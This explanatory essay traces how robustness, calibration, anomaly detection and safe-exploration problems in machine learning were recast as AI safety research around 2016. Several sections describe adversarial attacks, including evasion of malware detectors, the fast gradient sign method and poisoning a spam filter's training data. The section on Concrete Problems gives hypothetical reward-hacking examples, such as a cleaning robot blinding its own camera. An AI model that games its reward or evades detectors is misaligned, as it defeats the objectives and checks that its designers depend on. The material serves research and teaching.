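# Relabeling mainstream machine-learning problems as safety research, 2016 to 2022

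## What does it mean to relabel a machine-learning problem as safety research?

Relabeling a machine-learning problem as safety research means presenting an existing research problem as a safety problem. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers worried about advanced artificial intelligence published safety agendas, which listed problems they argued should be solved to reduce harm from AI and invited others to work on them. Many of these problems were already familiar in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. Researchers in that field had for years studied how to keep a model accurate on unusual inputs, how to make it detect inputs unlike those it had learned from, and how to make its stated confidence match its accuracy. Calling this relabeling does not imply bad faith or a lack of effect. It remains unclear whether the new name changed what researchers did or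 was mostly applied to work that would have happened anyway.

One example is the problem of spotting unfamiliar images. In *Novelty Detection in Images by Sparse Representations*, Boracchi, Carrera and Wohlberg (2014) built a program to monitor nanofibre production, where a scanning electron microscope takes far more photographs than people can inspect. The program learned from small patches of flawless images to rebuild such patches from a few stock pieces. It counted a patch as an anomaly if the reconstruction was poor or needed many pieces. Boracchi and his co-authors classed the work as novelty detection and gave factory and biomedical monitoring as its uses. *Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection* (Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues, 2013) addressed a version of the problem closer to later research, recognising when a photograph shows a kind of object the system never learned.

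In *PixMix* (December 2021), Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues tried training image classifiers on photographs mixed with fractals and other dreamlike pictures. One of their five tests measured how well a classifier tells unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They still called that test anomaly detection, but they called the whole set safety tasks. They said openly that earlier researchers had tackled the five problems separately and that the properties in question "can be thought of as safety measures". The question is recognisably the same as in 2014, though the methods have little in common.

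Relabeling a machine-learning problem as safety research can take as little as one sentence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) opens with ordinary reasons for wanting a classifier to flag its own likely mistakes. For example, a medical system should pass difficult cases to a doctor. The paper then ties the problem to AI safety in a single sentence, citing an agenda published the same year. Removing that sentence would not change any of the experiments, though this doesn't settle why Hendrycks and Gimpel chose the problem.

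### The problems in plain words

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It learns from training data, such as thousands of photographs with the right answers attached, and its developers then measure it on test data, photographs they held back from training. Both sets usually come from the same source. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption, and it often fails in use. A good test score is poor evidence of how the classifier will perform on data from a different source.

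Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, interviewed Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who had recently moved from Google to OpenAI, who gave the example of a speech recogniser that learned from unaccented American speakers against a clean background. It does very well on similar speech and terribly on accented or noisy speech. Robustness is how well a model keeps working on unusual or changed inputs, including those an adversary picks.

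An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. In the PixMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues let an attacking program shift each colour value in a small photograph by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. The attack made a standard classifier with 100 categories get about 97% of the images wrong. Their own method, which they present as an improvement on every measure they tested, reduced the error rate to 93%.

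Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input is unlike the training data. It is less demanding than robustness because the model only has to flag the unfamiliar input, not handle it correctly. Researchers treat it as a form of anomaly detection. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it identified the noise as a digit with 91% confidence on average, so high confidence alone doesn't show that an input is familiar. Yet confidence tended to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and this difference is enough for a crude detector. In one test, the familiar images were photographs of ten kinds of object, and the unfamiliar ones were pictures of scenes from another collection. A familiar image received higher confidence than an unfamiliar one about 95% of the time.

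Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that when a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. An inaccurate model can still be well calibrated if its stated confidence is suitably low. The harder case is a model that is well calibrated on familiar data but far too confident on other data.

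Grouping these problems as one subject was a choice, and they fit together less naturally than the common heading suggests. Training a classifier on adversarial examples makes it harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs. The PixMix paper reports from earlier work that some techniques that help with shifted data hurt anomaly detection.

### Two communities around 2015

Most people working on these problems in 2015 wanted reliable systems and did not think of themselves as one field. Amodei told Conn's listeners that he had found a fair amount of earlier work on how machine-learning systems fail, but that it was scattered across largely unrelated parts of the literature and often tied to particular applications. Surveys of anomaly detection support his account, at least for that area. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution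 detection" only to 2017 and lists four older problems (anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection) that share its goals and developed in isolation. Salehi and colleagues give an example of the resulting duplication. The method of showing a detector some outliers from other datasets during training appeared as both "outlier exposure" and "background modeling", a similar method appeared in semi-supervised anomaly detection, and each literature treated the idea as new.

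This work was always partly about safety in the everyday sense. *A review of novelty detection* (2014), a survey by researchers at the University of Oxford, lists critical systems among the applications. Such systems produce plenty of data on normal running and very little on breakdowns, so a detector that learns only what is normal is especially useful for them. The older work did not connect this kind of safety to the long-term future of AI.

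A much smaller group cared about little else. Its best-known figures were the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. They warned about superintelligent AI, meaning systems smarter than humans, and Amodei described them as coming "from outside the ML field". *MIRI's Approach*, the institute's account of its method, describes an organisation that did almost entirely technical research, though not necessarily in machine learning, and selected researchers for proficiency in mathematics and computer science. In a 2016 talk published in the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI speaker presented an agenda based on present-day machine learning as a new project, which suggests, but does not prove, that there had been little earlier contact with the field. Chris Olah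 of Google, announcing the 2016 agenda he had written with Amodei and others in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described most earlier discussion of AI safety as "very hypothetical and speculative". He had an interest in drawing that contrast, but the opinion was common and he put it politely. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worry about long-term AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

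In the summer of 2016, Conn watched four White House symposia on AI and found it odd that researchers kept insisting the talks should stick to short-term issues. The same researchers described their own work on control, transparency and bias, which she thought mattered for advanced systems too. People focused on short-term issues and people concerned with advanced systems were already working on overlapping subjects, but they lacked a shared vocabulary for the overlap, or perhaps didn't want one.

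The separation was also incomplete. In January 2015, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* gave examples of research that would help keep AI "robust and beneficial". Established AI researchers such as Thomas Dietterich, Eric Horvitz and Demis Hassabis gave feedback on it, as did Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time. More than 8,000 people signed the accompanying open letter, but signing took little effort and is weak evidence of what research a signatory did afterward.

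Amodei saw a "middle space" between the scattered technical papers and the visionary writing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) acknowledged a large existing literature and argued that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence. It relabeled old machine-learning problems as safety problems, and it turned the worry about safety into something machine-learning researchers could work on without believing in superintelligence.

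### Renaming, redirection and recruitment

Relabeling a problem can have different outcomes. In renaming, only the label changes, and the same people study the same questions with the same methods as they would have without it. In redirection, the label changes which questions researchers study, how they study them, or who does the studying. The simplest case of redirection is when people already in the field switch problems. Recruitment is redirection in which the label attracts people who would otherwise have worked on something else entirely. It is worth distinguishing because it adds researchers to a problem without taking them from a neighbouring one.

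Suppose that in 2019 a doctoral student, Vera, publishes a method that lets a program for reading chest X-rays detect scans from a type of machine that was not represented in its training data. Her paper's introduction cites a safety agenda.

Perhaps a hospital had asked Vera's laboratory for such a detector two years before, and she added the citation because her adviser thought reviewers would like it. In that case, the work was renamed. If she had been trying to raise the accuracy of the same X-ray program by another half a percent, then read the agenda and decided that unfamiliar scans were the more important problem, she was redirected. If she was on her way to a career in physics until an AI safety fellowship paid for her to do this work instead, she was recruited. The paper could be word for word the same in all three cases, so readers can't tell from it alone what would have happened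 without the safety agendas, which is called the counterfactual.

The counterfactual question is what the field would have done without the fellowship, as well as what Vera would have done. If a rival laboratory would have published much the same detector six months later, the fellowship changed her life a good deal but advanced the field's knowledge by only half a year. A paper that only renames existing work might still change what someone else works on, if he finds it while searching for safety research.

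Real cases are less clear. The PixMix study tested whether one method could improve all five properties at once. That question comes naturally to someone who already thinks of the five as a set, so the label may have shaped the research. But the paper also cites earlier work that measured how standard techniques improve some of these properties while worsening others, so a researcher with no interest in the label could have asked the same question.

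### Why a label can matter, and why counting labels is not enough

A label can affect who gets funded, hired and cited without changing a paper's content. A foundation with a budget for AI safety has to decide which applicants are eligible, and a laboratory hiring for a safety team has to decide whose past work counts. Vera's detector qualifies more easily under one name than under the other. Names affect citations because researchers search by keyword and read within their own literature. Salehi and colleagues found the same outliers trick under different names, a small example from within machine learning that involves no dispute about AI risk.

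Relabeling could also affect policy. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that regulators can set higher and more practical standards if researchers have ready-made safety solutions to offer. A regulator looking for these solutions would probably search under "AI safety" before checking *Signal Processing*, the journal that published the Oxford survey of novelty detection.

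The same label can put people off. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to the close association of AI safety with existential risk, the possibility that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity. They argue that it may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of catastrophe. Their subject is a later and louder debate, but the researchers at the White House symposia would have fitted their description.

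Counting papers cannot settle whether machine-learning problems were relabeled as safety research, because the whole field was growing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for AI papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", along with terms for stages in a system's life. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, and screened the total down to 383. Yearly publications in this set grew from 2016, the year of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute part of that growth to the spread of deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, throughout computing in the same years. Papers on robustness would have increased with the rest of the field even if nobody had called them safety research.

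The screening could exclude a paper if its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. This rule is sensible for describing a field but bad for measuring the effect of a label, because a researcher can satisfy it by adding a sentence to an introduction. A count based on it can therefore rise through renaming alone. It can also miss real change. If Vera had switched problems because of an agenda and then described her detector purely as a tool for radiologists, the label would have changed her research without changing the count.

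## What had machine learning done on these problems before 2016?

By 2015, researchers had formal definitions and working methods for distribution shift, adversarial inputs, calibration and anomaly detection. Much of this came from statisticians trying to improve surveys, engineers designing spam filters and security researchers trying to protect computer networks.

### Distribution shift

A model learns to predict the right answer y, such as "spam" or "legitimate", from an input x, such as an email. It learns from data with distribution p0 and then has to work on data with distribution p*. If the two could differ in any way, the training data would be no guide to p*, so every method assumes that something stays the same. The usual assumption, called covariate shift, is that the mix of inputs may change but the probability of each answer given the input does not: p0(y|x) = p*(y|x).

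The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira gave the standard remedy in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. His method, called importance weighting, weights each observation by p*(x)/p0(x), so that inputs that are rare in the training data but common in use count for more. He showed that with enough data this ratio is the best weight when the model is too simple to fit the truth exactly. He had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed cases differ from the whole population.

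Suppose a spam filter blocks every message that contains an image and passes all others. Its developers test it on company mail, where 90% of messages are plain text and 10% contain images. Of the text messages, 5% are spam, which the filter lets through. Of the image messages, 30% are legitimate, which it blocks. Its error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%.

The company then installs the filter in its design department, where half the messages contain images. Under the covariate-shift assumption, the error rate there will be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. The developers can work this out from the old test messages, without checking any of the designers' mail by hand. They weight each text message by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each image message by 0.5/0.1 = 5, which makes the weighted error on the old messages 17.5%.

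But this estimate depends heavily on a few image messages. The table shows the effect of making images rarer in a test set of 1,000 messages, while half of the design department's mail still has images. The last column gives the standard error, roughly how far a typical estimate falls from the true 17.5%.

| Test messages with images | Weight on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2.7 points |
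| 1% | 50 | 8.6 points |
| 0.1% | 500 | 27 points |

In the bottom row, the developers can expect one image message in their whole test set. About 37% of the time they will have none, and the estimate will be 2.5%. If they have exactly one and the filter gets it wrong, that message alone adds 50 percentage points. The variance depends on the average squared weight, which is the sum of p*(x)²/p0(x) over all inputs, so it grows without limit as p0(x) approaches zero for any input that matters in use. If p0(x) is exactly zero, the test set can't include that input, so reweighting can't account for it.

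The assumption may also be false. Designers send each other a lot of legitimate pictures, so perhaps only 40% of their image messages are spam, compared with 70% in the rest of the company. The filter would then be wrong about 60% of their image messages and 32.5% of their mail overall, but the weighted estimate would still be 17.5%. Nobody could detect the mistake without labelled messages from the department. Amodei and colleagues considered this a particular problem for safety, because a model can fail without anyone noticing.

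Most early research tried to find better weights. According to the literature review in *Stratified Learning* (2021), the first methods estimated the two distributions separately and divided one by the other, while methods published between 2007 and 2009 estimated the ratio directly. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes how Shimodaira had also proposed flattening the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. For example, a power of one half turns a weight of 500 into about 22. Flattening makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

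In 2009, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues collected this work in a book, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. They wrote that the problem had received "relatively little attention in the machine learning community until recently". Their opening example is a spam filter that takes years to develop, by which time the spam has changed. Two of the four editors worked in Microsoft Research's Online Services and Advertising Group, which would have had its own reasons to care about the problem. The topic was therefore active well before 2015, though far from finished. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) still describes much of the existing work as assuming that the weights either have an upper limit or are already known exactly.

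### Adversarial inputs

A spammer who rewrites his messages to get past a filter also causes a distribution shift, but one that depends on the filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that methods for data that drift over time did not account for this dependence. They modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer gains if a message gets through but loses something for each change he makes to it.

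Dalvi and colleagues used a naive Bayes spam filter, which adds up a score for each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a message is 3 points over, and each innocent-looking word the spammer adds takes off 1.5 points and costs him 1. Two words get the message through, so he adds them only if delivery is worth more than 2 to him. The researchers worked out the lowest-cost disguise for each message, then built a filter that accounts for it. In their spam experiments, it greatly outperformed the ordinary filter. They assumed that both sides know each other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter perfectly.

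Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows a spam filter perfectly, and studied an attacker who has to reverse-engineer it. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the training data instead, and made SpamBayes, a real spam filter, useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages.

These early attacks on finished filters mostly worked against linear classifiers, which, like naive Bayes, add up weighted features. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, recounts that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. This was weak evidence that the detector was secure, because they had in effect designed the attack to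 beat linear classifiers.

Biggio and Roli presented a better attack the same year with Šrndić, Laskov and others. They later posted a version of the paper online, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017). The attack starts with a malicious file x0 and searches for a file x that makes the detector's score for malice, g(x), as low as possible while staying within a fixed distance of x0: d(x, x0) ≤ dmax. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the file a little in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

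They tested the attack on detectors that count keywords in a PDF's internal structure. Removing parts of a PDF can break it, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who couldn't inspect the detector and had to practise on a substitute trained on 100 files did only slightly worse. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, mainly because their scores were so flat in places that gradient descent had no direction to follow. When the researchers also pushed the altered files to resemble legitimate ones, the attack worked far better on the networks.

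At about the same time, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the problem by asking what neural networks for recognising images had learned. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel value in its allowed range. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to need visible changes to the object or its background and were surprised when imperceptible ones were enough.

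In the paper, a network still had 51% accuracy on handwritten digits that random noise had made hardly readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one model also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation of these examples that applies even to linear models. If a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and adds the results, moving every input by ε in the most harmful direction changes the total by εmn. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and shifts of 0.01, the total changes by 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and change it by only about 0.03. A photograph has far more than 1,000 pixel values, so shifts too small to see can add up to a large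 effect.

This suggested a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image, J is the loss that training minimises, and θ denotes the model's parameters. The gradient ∇x J measures how changing each pixel affects the loss. The method keeps only the sign of each effect and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Szegedy and colleagues had needed a computationally intensive search for each image, whereas this method needs only one gradient calculation.

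When each pixel was changed by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues then used adversarial training, which means training on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, on a larger network of the same kind. The error rate fell to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits, and a good part of the paper is about this benefit.

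The two lines of research measured different things because they had different aims. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that causes a mistake, which is informative about the network. A real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change. Biggio and colleagues noted that a file that barely evades a detector is easy to catch by moving the threshold, so a sensible attacker tries to make the detector misclassify it with high confidence. Biggio and Roli consider the later focus on tiny changes a misconception about security. If they are right, the arrival of deep learning had redirected research on adversarial inputs before the 2016 agenda existed.

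Biggio and Roli also object to dating the field from 2014. They helped found it, so they have an interest in an earlier date, but the evidence supports them. Besides the spam papers, they cite a 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a yearly workshop on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. Deep-learning researchers had also begun to work on defences by 2015. Goodfellow and colleagues mention two attempts from 2014, neither of which kept top accuracy on ordinary images, and *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) proposed another defence.

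### Calibration

A calibrated classifier satisfies P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every level of confidence c. If blocking a legitimate message is nine times as bad as letting spam through, a spam filter should block a message only when its estimated chance of being spam is above 90%. That rule works only if about 90% of the messages given a 90% chance of being spam are in fact spam. The filter built by Dalvi and colleagues also weighed probabilities against the harm of each kind of error.

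Researchers use reliability diagrams to check calibration visually. They sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, then plot the share of correct predictions in each bin against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Weather forecasters had been checking their probabilities in similar ways for decades.

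Expected calibration error reduces a reliability diagram to a single number. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) introduced it under that name. For each bin, the researcher multiplies the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy by the bin's share of all predictions, then adds the results to get the error.

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
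|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The expected calibration error is 0.105, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on average. The model is right 73% of the time. If it always reported 73% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

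Platt scaling is a way to correct poor calibration. John Platt designed it around 2000 for support vector machines, a popular kind of classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities. His method converts a score s to the probability 1/(1 + exp(As + B)) and chooses A and B to fit examples kept out of training. With A = −1 and B = 0, a score of 2 becomes 88%. If the classifier is overconfident on the held-out examples, the fit might give A = −0.5 instead, and the same score becomes 73%. The scores stay in the same order, so the method changes the probability attached to each answer but not which answers rank as most likely to be right. By 2013 the method was routine enough that Biggio and colleagues cited Platt in passing when they treated such a score as an estimate of a probability.

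Calibration was a smaller subject than adversarial inputs, and for neural networks it may have looked nearly solved. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared many kinds of classifier and found that naive Bayes pushed probabilities too close to 0 and 1, boosted trees pushed them away from 0 and 1, and the neural networks of the time were well calibrated. Results published after 2016 showed that many much deeper networks were not.

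### Anomaly detection and the option to abstain

The textbook way to detect an anomaly is to estimate p(x), how common each kind of input is in the training data, and flag a new input if its p(x) is below a threshold. Estimating p(x) is hard when an input has many features. One-class learning avoids some of the difficulty by drawing a boundary around most of the training data and treating everything outside it as anomalous. In the version Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues developed around 2000, the user sets in advance the largest share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary. Like the nanofibre monitor, the method needs no examples of anomalies.

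Novelty detection had used such methods for years. Amodei and colleagues cite a 1988 survey of the related problem of detecting changes in signals. Another large use was network security, where a detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. By 2006, researchers were already studying attacks that disguise malicious traffic as normal, and Biggio and colleagues compared their own technique of imitating legitimate files to those attacks.

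Open-set recognition combines anomaly detection with ordinary classification. The system must either sort an input into one of the categories it knows or answer "none of these". Scheirer and colleagues formalised the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They penalised a classifier for labelling regions far from any training example as a known category.

The option to abstain is older than all of these methods. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow analysed a recogniser that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and d for declining, an answer that is right with probability p has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the recogniser should decline whenever 1 − p is greater than d. If d is 0.2, it should answer only when its answer is at least 80% likely to be right.

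Chow's rule depends on trustworthy probabilities, and a classifier's probabilities are least trustworthy for inputs unlike its training data. Biggio and colleagues explained in 2013 that a classifier's score separates the known categories without taking p(x) into account, so almost nothing constrains the score in regions with no training data. They suggested penalising classifiers for calling such "blind spots" legitimate, which would in effect build some anomaly detection into a malware filter. Their purpose was to catch infected PDFs, but the idea overlaps with what researchers later studied as out-of-distribution detection.

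### Safe exploration

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. The program has to explore by trying actions that don't look best so far. A simple method is to pick an action at random a fixed share of the time. If that share is 1%, a robot helicopter that makes 1,000 decisions per flight takes about 10 of them at random. Random actions are harmless in a video game but could crash the helicopter.

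Researchers had formalised safe exploration in several ways. One keeps the probability of a very bad outcome below a chosen limit while maximising reward. Another lets the program explore only where it can undo what it has done. The methods included learning from expert demonstrations, practising in simulation, and handing control to a trusted backup program before the situation becomes unrecoverable. When engineers could list the dangers in advance, they could also hard-code responses, such as a rescue manoeuvre for a helicopter that comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their five problems and referred readers to two existing reviews. They also noted that nobody had yet combined deep neural networks with the methods that penalise rare disasters. The older literature on this problem already used the word "safe", usually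 to mean that the robot should not break itself or anything nearby.

### Motives before 2016

Commercial and security motives are easy to find in this literature. Dalvi and colleagues listed fraud detection, counter-terrorism and web search among the areas where adversaries manipulate data. The regional government of Sardinia supported the work in the PDF paper, partly through a project on sharing multimedia securely over social networks, according to the paper's acknowledgments. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) lists spam filtering, speaker identification and brain-computer interfaces among the uses of reweighting, and most of the papers it cites for them date from 2006 to 2012. Szegedy and colleagues, by contrast, were mainly curious about how neural networks work.

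Deep learning reopened several of these questions because the older answers did not carry over easily. The PDF detectors used about 100 keyword counts, but a photograph can have more than 100,000 pixel values, and estimating p(x) or a ratio of two distributions is far harder with that many inputs. Deep networks were also becoming good enough to use in products, so their failures mattered more. For these reasons, researchers would have returned to these problems even without a safety agenda, though perhaps in smaller numbers or to different versions of the problems.

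## How did the agendas of 2015 to 2018 bring these problems under the name of safety?

Between 2015 and 2018, several groups published lists of research problems that included both established topics in computer science and worries about much more capable AI. The best known is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), but an earlier document had already offered one way to connect the two.

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* to accompany the 2015 open letter. It divides research on robust AI into verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (ensuring that a system that meets them doesn't still do harm), security and human control. These four headings appear in both a short-term list, which covers things like self-driving cars and automated trading, and a long-term list,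 which covers systems that might surpass people at most mental work. Under verification, the short-term list includes an operating-system kernel that engineers had checked mathematically, and the long-term list includes the problem of verifying a system that keeps rewriting itself. Existing work on verification could thus count as a start on the long-term problem without changing.

Russell and his co-authors justified the long-term list by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down. They also covered unemployment, liability law and autonomous weapons. The result is more like a survey of relevant fields than a list of projects, and a doctoral student in machine learning would have had trouble finding an experiment in it to run the next month.

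### Accidents and the cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues narrowed the subject to accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer has an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. This definition excludes harm that attackers cause on purpose and harm that a designer foresees and accepts. They listed security, misuse, privacy, fairness, transparency and economic effects as related problems that they supported work on but did not cover.

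As a result, adversarial examples are not among the five main problems, although researchers had studied them for years. They come up mainly as a weakness in reward functions. For example, if a neural network scores a robot's performance, the robot might find a situation that wrongly gets an excellent score.

Amodei and colleagues sorted the five problems by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The objective function, the formula that scores how well a system is doing, may be wrong. It may be right but take too much time or effort to evaluate often. Or it may be right and practical to evaluate often, but the system does damage because it is still learning or because it learned from poor data.

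| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own vision |
| Objective too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throws out a stray phone with the candy wrappers, because it can't keep asking what belongs to whom |
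| Faulty learning | Safe exploration | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
| Faulty learning | Distribution shift | Uses harsh chemicals in an office because they worked on a factory floor |

This scheme does not depend on how intelligent the robot is. Amodei and colleagues set superintelligence aside partly because they thought, as they noted critics had already argued, that such scenarios tended to produce imprecise speculation. They expected the same five problems to matter more as AI systems became more capable and took on more important work. This assumes that what researchers learn from a weak system will still help with a strong one.

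### Old problems and new ones

Amodei and colleagues found "a sizable body of prior work" on two of their five problems, distribution shift and safe exploration, and devoted much of those sections to reviewing it. For side effects and reward hacking, and to a lesser extent scalable oversight, they wrote that "less prior work exists", so they tried to define the problems and suggest ways to attack them.

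In their review of distribution shift, Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often performs well on unfamiliar data and also detects when it is performing badly. Importance weighting had mostly served the first aim, while anomaly detection, calibration and the option to abstain served the second. The review treated all of these as parts of one problem, which put several scattered literatures under a single heading.

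It also brought in tools from outside machine learning, including models economists had long used that make assumptions about only part of a distribution. For example, suppose that y = w·x + v, where v is random noise that averages zero for every value of x. With enough data, a researcher can recover w without knowing anything else about the noise. If the relationship really is linear, predictions based on w will have the smallest possible average squared error even if the mix of inputs changes completely.

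Another approach estimates a model's error rate on new data without any correct answers. Suppose the design department with the unusual mail runs three spam filters on the same messages. Each filter is equally accurate on spam and on legitimate mail, and the filters make their mistakes independently. Two filters with accuracies a and b will then agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the messages. If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of messages, the only accuracies above 50% that fit are 90%, 80% and 70%. But if all three filters wrongly block the designers' pictures, their shared mistakes will count as agreement, and the estimated accuracies will be too high.

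Amodei and colleagues also proposed a test in which a speech recogniser is trained on a standard dataset and its confidence must stay accurate on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcriptions are poor. The recogniser must also perform no worse on the original data. They noted that this would have obvious practical value. A company that sells speech recognition could have set the same challenge without thinking about safety, so this part of the agenda is a good candidate for mere relabeling.

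Researchers had paid less attention to what a system should do after it notices an unfamiliar input. It could ask a person, but it may not know what to ask or have time to wait. A robot could also move closer to a speaker it can't hear, or try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. Amodei and colleagues believed that such options were mostly unexplored for reinforcement learning. So even in the best-studied areas, they used the review to point researchers towards questions that earlier work had not addressed.

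On safe exploration, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly summarised existing work, as Amodei said in a recorded interview with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Its main proposal was a collection of simulated environments with many different kinds of trap, so that a program couldn't pass by memorising one of them. The traps would have to be predictable enough for a careful program to avoid, much as a person who wants to learn about tigers knows to buy a book rather than a tiger.

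Side effects needed more justification as a research problem, because a designer worried about a robot breaking a vase can simply subtract points for it. Amodei and colleagues replied that nobody can list in advance everything a robot should leave alone, and that these things are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a general solution might carry over from one to the other.

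The obvious general solution is to penalise the robot in proportion to the distance d(s, s₀) between the room's current state s and its initial state s₀. But this gives the robot a reason to prevent all change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, so that the robot is penalised only for its own effects. It is then unclear what doing nothing means for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The choice of distance matters too, since a spinning fan can count either as a constant feature of the room or as something constantly changing.

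Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising a robot for having too much influence. An existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is the largest amount of information that an agent's possible actions can carry about what happens next. But empowerment is a poor measure of harm. A button that cuts off power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. If someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is as high as possible, even if its actions affect nothing except those notes. A robot penalised for empowerment might even break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

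Amodei and colleagues made a similar case for reward hacking. They collected cases from unrelated fields and looked for shared causes, which answered the possible objection that each badly chosen objective is one designer's mistake and not a topic for research. In one case, a program evolving a circuit to keep time produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. In another, an advertising system showed popular ads in larger type, which made them more popular still. They also imagined a robot rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes along with cleaning. The robot could earn its reward by pouring the bleach down the drain. Engineers had seen such failures before but had usually fixed them one at a time.

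Scalable oversight falls in between. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a program that is shown its reward in only 10% of its practice runs and testing whether it learns nearly as fast as one shown its reward in every run. They wrote that a good method would probably be useful for reinforcement learning even if it did not help with safety.

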